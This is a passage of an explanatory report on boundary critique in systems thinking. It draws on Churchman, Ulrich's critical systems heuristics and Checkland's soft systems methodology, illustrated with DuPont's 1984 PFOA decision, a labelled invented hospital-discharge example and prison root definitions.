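# Boundary critique in critical systems heuristics and soft systems methodology

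## What is a system boundary, and why would anyone dispute one?

Boundary critique is the practice of making explicit, questioning and sometimes challenging the choices about what and whom a description of a system covers. It belongs to systems thinking, a family of approaches in engineering, management and planning that study how parts work together as a whole. Nobody can describe everything, so every plan or evaluation leaves out some facts and some people, and these omissions can decide the result. Most of the tools for examining them come from soft systems methodology (SSM), which Peter Checkland and colleagues developed at Lancaster University from 1969, and critical systems heuristics (CSH), which the Swiss scholar Werner Ulrich first published in 1983.

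A decision at the American chemical company DuPont in May 1984 shows how much can depend on a boundary choice. DuPont used a compound called PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and released it into the Ohio River, into landfills and through the plant's smokestacks. Company scientists knew by then that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. Employees had also quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area, and it contained PFOA. The heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, continue with equipment that would cut the emissions, or continue without that equipment. They chose to continue without it, and DuPont more than doubled production.

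Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed the sums from internal documents that emerged in litigation. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total when discounted to 1984. It would have protected shareholders from lawsuits and fines. DuPont paid penalties worth about $100 million in 1984 terms, most of them decades later. On those figures, the incinerator was worth buying only if the chance of being caught and punished was above 19 per cent. No document records what chance the executives had in mind, but there is reason to think it was lower. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies a limited amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 overdue reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

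Shapira and Zingales estimate the health cost to the 70,000 people who drank the water in the six nearest districts at $369 million, again in 1984 terms. Including that cost, the incinerator would have paid for itself even if it had prevented only a tenth of the harm. Both calculations cover the same plant and the same incinerator at the same price, but they lead to opposite conclusions because they include different people's losses.

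DuPont considered its workers' health as well as its profits. It had set strict exposure limits for them, and it had moved women out of the PFOA unit after two of seven babies it monitored had eye and nostril defects. At the 1984 meeting, the executives heard that workers' exposure was below the limits. The memo on their options contains no discussion of what exposure would be acceptable for the community. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. The company's boundary included its employees but not the community, perhaps without anyone choosing to draw it there.

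### System, environment and boundary

The American operational researcher Russell Ackoff gave plain definitions of the standard terms in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971). A system is a set of interrelated elements, each connected to every other directly or indirectly. Its environment is everything outside it that can change its state, meaning the properties of the system that matter to the inquiry. An architect may treat a house with its wiring, heating and plumbing as one system. A mechanical engineer may treat the heating as the system and the house as its environment, while a social psychologist may treat the family as the system and the house as its environment. Ackoff concluded that systems are both objective and subjective, since the researcher's interests determine which elements belong to the system and which to its environment.

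His definition of environment includes only what can affect the system, so it leaves out people whom the system affects but who cannot affect it. The shareholders' calculation at DuPont is similarly limited, because it includes the people drinking the water only as a risk of being sued.

In the narrow sense, a boundary separates a system from its environment. Writers on boundary critique also use the word for the line between what counts as relevant and what is left out of consideration. A boundary judgment is a decision, conscious or not, about which facts, values and people count as relevant to a system or to a claim. Ulrich (2001), in *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique*, holds that both the meaning and the validity of professional proposals depend on such judgments. For example, no one can tell whether "The incinerator is not worth the money" is true until someone specifies whose money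 and whose losses are in question.

### Hard and soft systems thinking

Engineers and operational researchers in the 1950s and 1960s rarely argued about boundaries because they treated the system and its goal as given. (Operational research applies mathematical models to practical decisions, such as how much stock to hold.) *Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland, 2000) describes an assumption shared by classic operational research, systems engineering and the systems analysis of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They all assumed that the world contains systems, that some work badly, and that an expert can engineer them to work better. To do so, the expert needs a stated objective, such as making a product at a set quality and rate, with set resources and within legal and financial limits. The assumption holds for many technical tasks. Checkland's examples are raising the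 output of a particular chemical plant and building a device that emits radio waves of a given length.

It can be hard to say what the system is in an organisation. Gwilym Jenkins, who founded the first systems department at a British university, at Lancaster in the mid-1960s, sent his researchers into outside organisations. He expected them to build up knowledge of systems such as production and purchasing, and then help design better ones. The researchers got stuck on what the system was and what its objectives were, questions that should have been easy. Checkland writes that the difficulty of answering them was usually one reason people thought they had a problem.

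Public policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. Checkland's example is the common agricultural policy of what is now the European Union. As he summarizes its founding treaty, the policy has three equally important objectives: higher productivity in farming, secure jobs in farming, and the best possible service to consumers. Progress towards any one hinders the other two. An analyst who insisted on a single objective would have to say that the policy exists to keep the three in a politically acceptable balance, but an engineer could not design a system from that objective. The boundary of a policy problem is as hard to define as its aim. A new road is a transport problem, but it also becomes a planning and environmental problem once someone asks what development it will bring to the land beside it, and other people are then entitled to a say.

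In *The Systemic Intervention Approach*, Midgley also criticises how early systems analysts dealt with power. They tended to work as expert consultants who accepted the client's agenda, and when a project disappointed, some of them built a bigger computer model. His recent project with a large food company in the Niger Delta shows what a client's agenda can omit. The company wanted to reduce waste, by which its managers meant waste on their own premises. Midgley and his colleagues also asked local community leaders, who said that the company was dumping carcasses and effluent near people's homes. The managers agreed that this was serious, but nobody in the company had raised it as part of the project. Workshops with both sides led to a plan to turn the waste into biogas to run a generator, which would also help with the power cuts that had been killing chicks in the incubators. The scheme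 needed twice as many chickens to produce enough waste, and senior management approved the investment.

This is a participant's account, and the public inspectorate was already threatening the company with rising fines, so the wider boundary does not fully explain the outcome. But unlike in DuPont's case, the people outside the boundary raised a problem whose solution also suited those inside it.

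Experiences like those at Lancaster led to the distinction between hard and soft systems thinking. Checkland bases the distinction on how the word "system" is used, though he accepts, as far as it goes, the account in many textbooks that hard methods suit well-defined technical problems and soft methods suit ill-defined human ones. Hard systems thinkers treat systems as things in the world that can be found and repaired, while soft systems thinkers see the world as complex and puzzling and use "system" to describe the organized way in which people inquire into it. When soft systems thinkers speak of "the health care system", they mean one way of looking at hospitals, patients and budgets, chosen because it may be useful, and they expect other people to look at these things differently.

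Advocates of hard and soft systems methods fell out badly in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Dwivedi and Midgley, in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson*, credit the British systems scholar Mike Jackson and Paul Keys with an influential settlement in 1984, which held that hard methods are more useful when the parties agree about the problem and the purpose, and soft methods when they disagree. The rule is sensible, but someone has to decide who the parties are before anyone can tell whether they agree. Midgley reports that Ulrich raised a version of this objection to Jackson's later work, arguing that nobody can know that a situation is free of hidden complexity or contested aims without first testing some boundary judgments. The DuPont memo of 1984 recorded a consensus, reached without asking the people who were drinking PFOA, that the chemical was no health hazard at low, long-term exposure.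 The company's medical and legal departments still favoured stopping production.

### Four authors

Four authors did most to develop these doubts into theory. C. West Churchman, an American philosopher and operational researcher, argued from the late 1960s that values determine where a boundary falls, so a responsible analyst should push it outwards to include as much of the world as possible, a process known as sweeping in. Checkland, who published his first full account of SSM in 1981, built into his method the principle that one situation can be described in several ways, each of which makes sense only from a declared worldview. In 1983, Ulrich gave up the hope of finding a boundary wide enough to be right and offered twelve questions that ordinary citizens as well as planners could use to examine any boundary and demand reasons for it. In a book published in 2000, Gerald Midgley of the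 University of Hull added a theory of marginalization, which deals with people and issues that fall inside one group's wider boundary but outside another's narrower one. He also combined boundary critique with a free choice of methods from other traditions.

Ulrich originally used "boundary critique" to name his own practice. Midgley uses the term more broadly, for a concern with boundaries that goes back to Churchman. This report uses the broader sense for convenience.

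### Partial in two senses

Ulrich's central claim is that the conclusions of every method are partial in two senses. According to Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, they are incomplete because they rest on a selection from all the considerations that might be relevant, and one-sided because they serve some parties better than others. This applies whether or not the method uses the language of systems. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) extends the claim to research, including how researchers define a problem and what they count as success.

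The two senses are linked through action. A description that leaves something out is merely incomplete until people act on it. Ulrich and Reynolds argue that its selectivity then turns into partiality, because some people gain and others have to bear the disadvantages. At DuPont, the memo did not discuss community exposure, and this gap became partiality when the executives made their decision with the memo in front of them.

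However, moving from the first sense to the second needs evidence in each case, because some omissions favour nobody. Shapira and Zingales put no value on the pleasure that cooks took in Teflon pans beyond what DuPont earned from them. That is a selection, but it has no bearing on whether to buy the incinerator, since production would have continued either way. They also left out damage to the environment, harm to anyone outside the six water districts, and any illness caused after 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA. These omissions do matter, because they make the harm look smaller and so favour DuPont. Since Shapira and Zingales state them, a reader can see that a wider boundary would only strengthen the conclusion that the incinerator was worth its cost to society.

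Every boundary leaves something out, so an omission alone is not enough reason to object to one. Ulrich and Reynolds say that selectivity is unavoidable, and ask people to handle it with care and let everyone concerned know about it. Someone who knowingly keeps quiet about a boundary judgment risks claiming too much, as Ulrich puts it in *A Brief Introduction to CSH*, because others receive the claim without its limitations. Disclosure also has limits. If DuPont had stated publicly that its exposure limits applied only to employees, its neighbours would have learned that they were excluded, but they would still have needed some way to dispute it.

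### Safety cases and their scope

A system boundary is unusually easy to see in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. Other safety-critical industries followed, and some developers of the most advanced AI models now include safety cases in their safety policies. The scope of a safety case sets which system, uses, harms, people and period it covers. Each of these is a boundary judgment, and an argument can be sound within its scope while the harm falls outside it. For example, a 1984 safety case for DuPont's plant that covered only whether workers' exposure was below the company's limits could have reported that it was, and would have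 contained nothing about the tap water.

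## How much of the world should an inquiry take in?

If a harm lies outside the boundary, the obvious remedy is to move the boundary outwards. C. West Churchman argued for this for most of his career, and also explained why nobody could finish doing it. He trained as a philosopher in Philadelphia, worked on ammunition testing for the US Army during the Second World War, and then helped to set up operational research as a university subject, in Cleveland and later at Berkeley. He also became one of the field's sharpest critics. He thought its practitioners solved a manageable piece of a problem and left the rest to somebody else.

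### Improving a part

Churchman's argument begins with the word "improvement". As Midgley explains it in *Systemic Intervention* (2000), a change that looks like an improvement within a narrow boundary may not look like one within a wider boundary, so anyone who claims an improvement is also making a claim about where the boundary belongs. Churchman wanted to know whether human intellect could "secure" improvement, meaning that the gain persists in the larger system. Ulrich's appreciation of his teacher, reprinted in 華人戴明學院's *Charles West Churchman* (2009), quotes an example from 1981. Churchman raised the possibility that the food programmes of the previous quarter century had made world starvation worse than it would have been without them.

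In *On Inquiring Systems*, Churchman (1962) had already worked out when it is safe to improve one part of a system alone. Suppose a system's performance T depends on two settings, x and y, which different departments control. If T(x, y) = A(x) + B(y), the departments can maximize T by each maximizing its own term. Churchman called such parts separable. Two men digging a trench are separable because the work of one simply adds to the work of the other. But if the effect of x depends on y, nobody can find the best x without knowing y. Churchman wrote that no department was separable in any production system he knew. The best purchasing policy depended on the production schedule, the best schedule depended on how managers deployed labour, and so on.

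Operational researchers use "suboptimisation" to mean improving a part by its own measure at the expense of the whole. A hospital that discharges patients early is a simple example. All the figures here are invented.

A hospital sends patients home two days sooner after hip surgery and saves £800 on each. The local council, which runs home care, then spends £1,000 more on each patient. Patients catch fewer infections at home than on the ward, a gain worth £600, but their relatives give up time worth £250 to look after them.

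| Whose gains and losses count | What the wider boundary adds | Total per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's | £800 saved on the ward | +£800 |
| The hospital's and the council's | £1,000 spent on home care | −£200 |
| Those of the hospital, the council, patients and relatives | £600 gain to patients, £250 loss to relatives | +£150 |

The policy is the same in every row, but the sign of the total changes twice. An analyst who stopped at the second row would have scrapped a policy that has a positive total in the third. The third row need not be the last. If the council found its £1,000 by cutting visits to other frail people, counting those people's losses could turn the total negative again. A positive total also does not mean that everyone gains, since the council and the relatives are worse off whichever row the analyst uses.

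The example also shows that the hospital cannot find its best discharge date from its own accounts, because that date depends on how much spare capacity the council's home-care service has. If the council's home-care staff had time to spare, the extra care might cost only £300, and early discharge would then be worth £500 to the two organisations together.

### Sweeping in, without end

Churchman took the phrase "sweeping in" from his philosophy teacher, Edgar A. Singer, who used it about measurement. Churchman (1970), in *Singerian Inquiring Systems*, illustrates it with the testing of bullets. A tester fires a sample through a standard barrel and records the speeds, which fall as the barrel wears. The readings disagree until the tester corrects for the wear. In the nineteenth century, Bessel accounted for discrepancies between readings by bringing in a psychological factor, the observers'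 reaction times. In each case the inquirer resolves an inconsistency by taking in a part of the world that the original account had ignored.

Disagreement is therefore useful, and Singer's rules keep producing it. When all the readings agree, the inquirer should measure more finely until they differ. When a theory fits its data well, the inquirer should look for a rival that fits them equally well. Such an inquiry has no natural end, but people ought to accept its results until further inquiry changes them. Richard Mason calls this kind of inquirer restless in a foreword to *Churchman's Inquiring Systems* (Linden, Kuhn and colleagues, 2007).

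The lack of an end is more awkward in planning, because the analyst needs to know about the whole before measuring the parts. In *On Large Models of Systems*, Churchman (1966) put this problem to computing specialists, who might have hoped that bigger machines would solve it. By his rough count, analysts could handle about 20 variables in 1945 and a million in 1965. He accepted that this growth would continue but said it would not help. For example, a firm's records show what it paid for an activity, but the firm may have managed the activity badly, and the planner needs to know what it would cost if managed well. To judge that, the planner has to know how the activity relates to all the others, which is what the model was meant to reveal. The £1,000 for home care has the same defect, because it may only be what a badly organised service costs.

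Churchman called this a vicious circle. It rules out certainty, but a planner can still make progress by starting from a provisional figure, building a model, using the model to correct the figure, and repeating the process. Singer's account of measurement works in much the same way. Somebody still has to decide when to stop, and Churchman holds that person responsible for the decision. In the piece that 華人戴明學院 reprinted, Ulrich reads Churchman as saying that not knowing the effects on the whole is no excuse, because the connections that make those effects hard to trace also make the planner responsible for them.

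### Nine conditions, twelve categories and four enemies

A planner who cannot take in everything can at least check what any plan has to contain. In *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971), Churchman set out nine conditions that must hold before anyone can conceive of something as a system:

1. It has a purpose.
2. It has a measure of performance.
3. It has a client, whose interests it serves.
4. It has components with purposes of their own, which together produce the performance.
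5. It has an environment, which affects performance but which the decision maker does not control.
6. It has a decision maker, who can change how the components perform.
7. It has a designer, whose picture of the system influences the decision maker.
8. The designer intends to serve the client.
9. Something guarantees that the designer's intention can be realised in the end.

Most of these are boundary judgments. In the first row of the hospital table, the council is part of the environment. In the second row, it is a component of the system, and the measure of performance changes too. The designer also decides how large the system can get. The blog Open Thinkering quotes an example from Churchman in which the designer of a house leaves the city to somebody else.

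In the 1970 draft of a chapter for the book, Churchman applied the list to inquiry itself. He made all mankind the client, perhaps including the dead, whose intentions the living might still honour. Ideally, everyone is also a decision maker and a designer, and one way to measure progress is by how far the same people have come to fill all three roles. He was less sure about the guarantee, and doubted the optimism of his account as soon as he asked what could underwrite it.

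*The Systems Approach and Its Enemies* (1979) extended the nine conditions to twelve "planning categories" by adding systems philosophers, the enemies of the systems approach, and significance. According to Ulrich and Reynolds, these three concern the meaning of a systems approach in general, while the first nine describe a particular system. Someone who has filled in the first nine for a hospital still has to ask what entitles a planner to judge by the whole, who rejects that way of judging, and whether the result matters.

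Churchman calls politics, morality, religion and aesthetics enemies of the systems approach because none of them judges a plan by its effect on the whole system. Campaigners who fight to keep one ward open do not have to care about the regional total. A nurse may refuse to send a confused man home to an empty flat, whatever the table shows. A dying woman may want her last days for prayer, and another patient may want to go home because she loves her garden. Putting a price on these wishes does not make them easier to understand.

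Churchman advised planners to know these enemies and love them. Planners can learn from them that thinking about the whole is itself one point of view, which people reject for ordinary and decent reasons. A planner who just adds each objection to the model as another cost has not understood the objection. In Midgley's reading, planners should test their ideas by seeking out the strongest opponents, arguing with them, and going ahead only if the ideas survive. This works well with an opponent who thinks the plan will fail, but it is harder to say what surviving would mean with the nurse, who may accept every figure and still refuse. Churchman wanted planners to keep such contradictions open instead of resolving them into a consistent account.

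### Does this demand the impossible?

Nobody can understand the whole system, so it seems odd to blame people for failing to. Churchman's demand is most exposed to this objection in *Wicked Problems* (1967), where he wrote that anyone who tames part of a wicked problem but not the whole is "morally wrong". Horst Rittel, a professor of architecture, had used the term in a seminar to describe social problems with confusing information, many clients and conflicting values. Churchman expected management scientists to find his claim ridiculous, because their teachers had told them to tackle only feasible problems.

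Churchman replied by asking what "feasible" means. In the 1966 paper, he argued that "do what is feasible" means either "do what can be done", which is empty, or "propose what others will accept", which is political advice and may be bad advice. A hospital manager who calls it unfeasible to count the relatives' time may mean only that the finance director would object.

He was also wary of the suggestion that planners should start somewhere and let experience correct their mistakes. The problem, he wrote, is to find out what people can do without going down irreversible paths to ruin. Four years earlier, Churchman had accepted that an organisation might treat a part as separable until that stopped working and then redesign it. The two positions are consistent if the earlier one applies to mistakes that can be undone and the later one to mistakes that can't. For example, a hospital can reverse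 its discharge policy next month, but DuPont could not retrieve a compound that does not break down.

Even so, the 1967 principle cannot guide action as it stands. Every plan for a wicked problem deals with only part of it, so under the principle, careful and reckless plans are both wrong. Doing nothing also leaves the problem untamed. Further inquiry takes time, and patients on the ward keep catching infections while the analyst works.

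Churchman was unconvinced by the usual defence of a limited study, which is that the analyst told the client about its limits. A large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the problem is under control, and a spoken caveat does little to correct it. He asked whether "informing" the manager means getting oneself legally in the clear or trying to reach a shared understanding of what remains unsolved.

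In 1966 Churchman suggested that analysts build two rival models of a question such as whether the United States should stay in Vietnam, one interpreting all the data in favour of current policy and the other interpreting all of it against. He observed that teams of analysts argue fiercely among themselves, then hide the argument when they brief the decision maker. Two models still don't take in the whole world, but each exposes assumptions that the other would have left unstated. Following Singer, he concluded that inquirers have done the best they can once they have put their ideas to the most severe test they can imagine.

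### Ulrich's answer

Werner Ulrich went to Berkeley in 1976 to work with Churchman and stayed for almost five years. A question from Churchman's *Challenge to Reason* (1968) had drawn him there: "How can we design improvement in large systems without understanding the whole system". In the appreciation that 華人戴明學院 reprinted, Ulrich recalls concluding that people can be rational without omniscience if they deal critically with the fact that they never have it. In *Can We Secure Future-Responsive Management Through Systems Thinking and Design?*, he holds that no conceivable systems approach could remove the underlying difficulties, though people can try to understand them.

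Ulrich therefore kept the whole system as an ideal but stopped treating it as something an inquiry could reach. He followed Kant, who held that reason needs the idea of a totality even though no one can ever experience it. Ulrich uses the idea of the whole to remind planners that every account leaves something out. This changes the meaning of "unfolding" a problem from taking in more of the world, as Churchman meant it, to bringing out what an account has left out and who decided to leave it out.

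At the second row of the hospital table, an analyst who followed Churchman would find out about the relatives. An analyst who followed Ulrich might do that too, but either way would state beside the −£200 that it excludes patients' health and relatives' time, and would ask the people concerned about the exclusion. They might ask the analyst to count their hours, or they might say that money is the wrong measure or that nobody had asked whether they were willing to provide the care.

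Midgley reports why Ulrich combines criticism with systems thinking. Criticism without a system boundary expands forever, since everything has a context that someone could question, and it ends up meaning nothing. Without criticism, systems thinkers come to treat boundaries as facts. Ulrich agrees that sweeping in more of the context is right in theory, but people have to act before the process is complete. They then need a way to justify the boundary they have reached, and he looks for it in debate among the people the plan concerns.

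This makes the task possible, but people can no longer claim that a plan is an improvement without qualification, only that they have defended it openly within a boundary they have declared. This approach also weakens the duty to keep looking. An analyst who has disclosed an omission has met a large part of Ulrich's demand, whereas Churchman would want to know why the analyst did not investigate it. Churchman's complaint about caveats applies here with some force. Ulrich's best defence is that the disclosure is meant for everyone the plan affects, not only the manager who commissioned the study, and that they may use it to argue back.

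Midgley notes that Ulrich also moves responsibility from the individual professional, where Churchman placed it, to the group that debates the plan. A group knows more than one analyst does, but it can also agree to ignore whoever is absent. Kristo Ivanov, another student of Churchman's work, pressed this point in *Some summary reflections, doubts, and hopes through critical thinking critically considered* (1991). He describes how judgments about where a boundary ought to lie still depend on a discussion that reaches consensus among those involved and those affected. Such a discussion requires people who are able and willing to yield to the better argument, but it was supposed to produce those people. Ulrich gives absent people some protection by asking participants to make only moral judgments that they would apply to everyone, though only those present apply this test.

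Ulrich also dropped Churchman's "enemies" from the framework. He kept twelve categories but redefined the last three to cover the people a system affects and the room they have to speak and disagree. Ulrich and Reynolds say he did this because the new categories, unlike Churchman's, help to describe an actual system. The change gives a relative who has lost working hours a clearer standing. The patient who misses her garden can still speak as someone affected, but the framework no longer has a category for the idea that beauty or prayer might be a reason to distrust planning altogether.

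## How does soft systems methodology describe one situation as several systems?

Churchman wanted planners to widen their description of a system, and Ulrich wanted them to say what it leaves out. People who use Checkland's soft systems methodology (SSM) write several descriptions of the same situation, each from one stated worldview. They then use the differences to start a discussion about what to change.

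### From systems engineering to SSM

SSM came out of action research, in which researchers join an organisation's attempt to change something and study what happens. No human situation repeats exactly, so researchers cannot rerun such a study like a laboratory experiment. Checkland therefore expects them to declare in advance the ideas they will use to interpret events, so that outsiders can retrace their reasoning and dispute it. Jackson (2025), in *The Future of Systems Thinking Through the Lens of Action Research*, calls SSM the best example of a systems methodology developed through action research.

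The Lancaster researchers declared systems engineering as the framework for their first studies, in 1969, using the version the Bell Telephone Company had developed from its own projects. Their first client was a failing textile company that had just hired a marketing director, the first senior manager it had appointed from outside. He had plenty of ideas, but the other managers distrusted him as an outsider, which limited what he could achieve. The team had to understand this distrust before it could change anything, but systems engineering offered no way to take it into account.

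A director of the British Aircraft Corporation then asked how to improve the project to build Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. Checkland and his colleague Dave Thomas modelled "a system to carry out the project", taking for granted that it was an engineering project. Checkland later thought that a political description might have been more useful. Britain wanted to join the European Common Market, and President de Gaulle of France, who was blocking its entry, treated the aircraft as a test of British sincerity. In an engineering model, the British government is a source of money outside the system. Checkland says they could also have modelled "a system to manage relations with the British Government", which would have put those relations at the centre.

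Because of such experiences, the team stopped looking for one correct description. Checkland published a first account of the new approach in 1972 and a seven-stage version in 1981. By 1990 he preferred to describe it as four activities, partly because the stages gave the false impression that it was a fixed procedure.

### The learning cycle

The four activities of soft systems methodology are finding out about a situation, building models of purposeful activity, using the models to question the situation, and deciding on action. Users move back and forth between them because they often discover during discussion that they need more facts or another model.

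Finding out about a situation usually starts with a "rich picture", a drawing of the people, processes and disputes involved. Checkland and the consultant John Poulter give the example of a new head teacher who must decide whether her school should take over its meals from the county. Some parents want healthier food at the same price, and the pupils want burgers and chips. The chairman of the governors, who also runs a catering company, urges her to take the meals over because the school could make a profit.

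The practitioner then lists the "issue owners", people who care about the situation or might be affected by the outcome. This list is an early boundary judgment, because each person on it suggests another worldview to model. Checkland and Poulter contrast it with the view of a senior manager at RAND, which would reduce the list to one person. The manager said that an analyst serves a decision-taker who must be "a legitimate holder of power".

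Practitioners also study the local culture (its roles, norms and values) and its politics. To understand the politics, they ask what people need to have to get their way, which might be a job title, charisma or the right to write the minutes. In one consultancy, two managers began to disagree during an interview, and one reminded the other that he was "NKT", which stood for "never knew Tom". Tom was the firm's late founder. The practitioners concluded that a change would succeed only if the people who had known Tom supported it.

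Each model sets out the activities that one purpose would require, seen from one worldview. It is a tool for asking questions about the organisation, not a description of it. Checkland and Poulter recall a distribution manager who kept modelling his department as it already ran, so he had nothing to compare the department with.

In the comparison, users often draw a chart with the model's activities down one side and questions along the other, such as whether anyone does the activity now, who does it, who else could, and how anyone would know whether it was going well. A mismatch need not be a fault, because the model is not an ideal, and people may decide that the organisation should be less like it.

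The discussion should identify changes that are desirable given the models and "culturally feasible", meaning possible for these people given their history and politics. Making those changes creates a new situation, so the cycle can start again.

### Root definitions and CATWOE

A model starts from a root definition, a short statement of what a system does, how, and why. The usual form is "do P by Q in order to achieve R". Checkland and Poulter's practice example is a householder's system to paint the garden fence (P), by hand (Q), in order to improve the look of the property (R). Q must be a plausible way of doing P. For example, asking patients for their views would not be enough to define a population's health-care needs.

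The checklist CATWOE helps users to see what a root definition contains:

- **Customers** are the people outside the activity who benefit or suffer from it.
- **Actors** carry it out.
- The **transformation** is the change it makes, such as turning an unpainted fence into a painted one.
- The **worldview** is the belief that makes this change meaningful.
- The **owner** could stop the activity or change it.
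- **Environmental constraints** are things the system takes as given, such as the law or a fixed budget.

Many users start with the transformation and the worldview. The output of a transformation must be the input in a changed state. Checkland complains that people break this rule by turning "need for food" into "food", although a need cannot become food.

Users also decide how they would judge the system. Efficacy is whether the transformation produces its intended result, efficiency is whether it does so with the fewest resources, and effectiveness is whether the result serves the longer-term aim. A headache pill is efficacious if the headache goes. It is inefficient if it costs too much or works very slowly, and it may be ineffective if the headache was a sign of a serious illness. Checkland and Poulter let users decide whether to add a test that the activity is morally right.

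### Where the boundary falls

The transformation does most to set the boundary, because the model contains only the activities needed to bring it about. At first the Lancaster team modelled production, marketing or research because companies had departments with those names, so the models had the same boundaries as the departments. In a petrochemical company, the team instead modelled a system to innovate. Its activities spanned several departments, and some were not happening anywhere in the company.

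The choice of owner determines whose longer-term aims the system must serve. Checkland places the owner in the wider system, at the level where someone could decide to stop the activity. Bergvall-Kåreborn, Mirijamdotter and Basden (2003), in *Reflections on CATWOE, a Soft Systems Methodology Technique for Systems Design*, found that most published studies name someone with formal authority. They point out that a restaurant's legal owner can close it, but a celebrated chef can ruin it by leaving.

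Analysts treat environmental constraints as given, and they tend to list the same ones every time, such as the existing structure, the company's resources and its objectives. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues suggest separating constraints that nature imposes, such as gravity, from those that people created and could change. In their experience, this often shows that a limit everyone had accepted as fixed is only a social norm.

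The definition of customers includes victims, but in 1979 Checkland warned against naming people whom a system affects only "at several removes". In his example, the customers of a system for planning production are the people who run production, not those who buy the product. This limit keeps a model manageable, but applying it at DuPont's plant would have meant naming the production staff and leaving out the people who drank the water. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues object that indirect effects often decide whether a system succeeds, and that the word "customer" draws attention to benefits. They also want analysts to consider people whom a system affects but who cannot influence it, though they do not settle how to fit them into CATWOE.

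### One prison, three systems

Brian Wilson (2025), a founding member of the Lancaster department, describes an attempt to measure value for money in the prison service in the guide *Soft Systems Methodology*. The costs were fairly easy to assess, but assessing value meant knowing what a prison is for. People said it was for removing rights and privileges, for controlling contact between offenders and the public, or for instilling society's norms and values.

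Wilson writes out a root definition and a CATWOE only for the security view. His definition does not state a longer-term aim, so "to protect the public" was added below. The other two definitions, and the activities and measures for all three, were invented to complete the example.

- **Punishment:** a government-owned system to remove rights and privileges from offenders, by confining them for the term a court has set, in order to give them the punishment they deserve.
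- **Security:** a prison-owned system to control contact between offenders and the public, by supervising permitted contact and acting on what staff find, in order to protect the public.
- **Rehabilitation:** a system owned by the prison service to instil society's norms and values in offenders, by teaching, work and treatment, in order that they live without crime after release.

| | Punishment | Security | Rehabilitation |
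|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Offenders and the victims of their crimes | Offenders and the public | Offenders |
| Actors | Prison officers | Prison officers | Teachers, work instructors and psychologists |
| Transformation | Offenders with their rights become offenders without some of them | Uncontrolled contact becomes controlled contact | Offenders who reject society's norms become offenders who accept them |
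| Worldview | Offenders deserve to lose their liberty | Supervision will control contact | People can change, and teaching and work will change them |
| Owner | The government | The prison | The prison service |
| Environmental constraints | Court sentences and the law on treating prisoners | Home Office requirements | Sentence lengths, the budget and employers' attitudes |

In the punishment model, staff read the terms of the sentence, work out which rights it removes, confine the offender, withhold those rights, and release the offender on the due date. The system is efficacious if offenders lose exactly the rights the sentence removes for the full term. It is efficient if it uses as few resources as possible, and effective if the punishment fits the crime. None of these tests depends on what offenders do after release or on the harm to any later victims, so a prison could pass all three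 and still release people who were more dangerous than when they arrived.

The activities in the security model are deciding which contact to permit, explaining the rules to prisoners and visitors, supervising visits, calls and letters, and acting on breaches. Efficacy is measured by how few escapes and forbidden contacts occur, and efficiency by how much staff time it takes to prevent them. The system is effective if serving prisoners commit few crimes against the public. None of these measures includes suicides or attacks by one prisoner on another. Offenders are among the customers in this CATWOE, but the measures leave out almost everything that happens to them, so naming people as customers does not ensure that their losses are counted.

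In the rehabilitation model, staff assess each offender, agree a plan, provide teaching, work and treatment, check whether the offender's attitudes and conduct have changed, and prepare for release. The measures are how many offenders change, what each change costs, and how many of them live without crime afterwards. Future victims now count, but past victims who want the offender punished do not. Staff would treat a wrongly convicted prisoner as someone with the wrong values. Because employers' attitudes are a constraint, the model contains no activity for persuading them to hire former prisoners.

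Whether a prison workshop is value for money depends on how the prison is defined. The workshop is something the prison should pay for under the rehabilitation definition, an unnecessary expense under the punishment definition, and a source of dangerous tools under the security definition. An auditor who adopted one definition without saying so could report a precise figure that was largely determined by that choice.

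None of the three models includes the loss to a child whose parent is in prison. To include it, someone would have to define another system, such as one to keep prisoners' families together. Vanguard Method's *Peter Checkland* quotes a longer list from Mike Jackson, which includes the prison as a "university of crime". Nobody intends that purpose, but modelling it would prompt useful questions, such as which prisoners share cells and what they learn from one another.

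### Accommodation and consensus

The three models also treat family visits differently. In one, visits are a privilege that staff may withhold; in another, they are a contact that staff must supervise; and in the third, they are a tie that could help a prisoner after release. People who hold these views may never agree on what a prison is for, but they might all tolerate more visits, closer searches, and a rule against cancelling visits for minor misconduct.

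Checkland calls such an arrangement an accommodation, meaning a version of the situation that people with different worldviews can live with. He thinks consensus, where people come to share a view, is rare and usually limited to matters nobody feels strongly about. He and Poulter complain that much of the literature wrongly treats consensus as the aim of SSM. Their example of an accommodation comes from strikes in the British coal industry, when union members still went down every mine each day to keep the pumps running. The two sides still disagreed about pay, but neither was willing to let the mines flood.

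A company that published and printed magazines used SSM to reach an accommodation between its publishers and printers, who had been quarrelling about where to print. Fully merging the two operations was out of the question, but both sides accepted a small part-time unit, with staff from each, to handle such decisions.

Smith and Midgley, in *Accommodation and critique*, argue that giving priority to an accommodation everyone can live with makes action more likely, but that the change may be modest because it has to be acceptable to conservative participants. A lone researcher's criticism, by contrast, may win no support and lead to nothing. The result also depends on who can block a proposal. When Checkland and Poulter first worked in the National Health Service in the early 1970s, they found that no change in an acute hospital could succeed without the support of senior consultants, so a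 "culturally feasible" change there was one that the consultants would accept.

### Does SSM leave power as it is?

Jackson (1982) made this a general criticism of soft methods in *The nature of soft systems thinking*. According to Houghton and Ledington's *The Evolution of Confusion* (2002), he held that SSM had a conservative bias, tended to confirm the status quo, and could never help the oppressed. He also followed John Mingers, another British systems scholar, in arguing that SSM made no provision for political structure. The management scholar Hugh Willmott later made a similar criticism.

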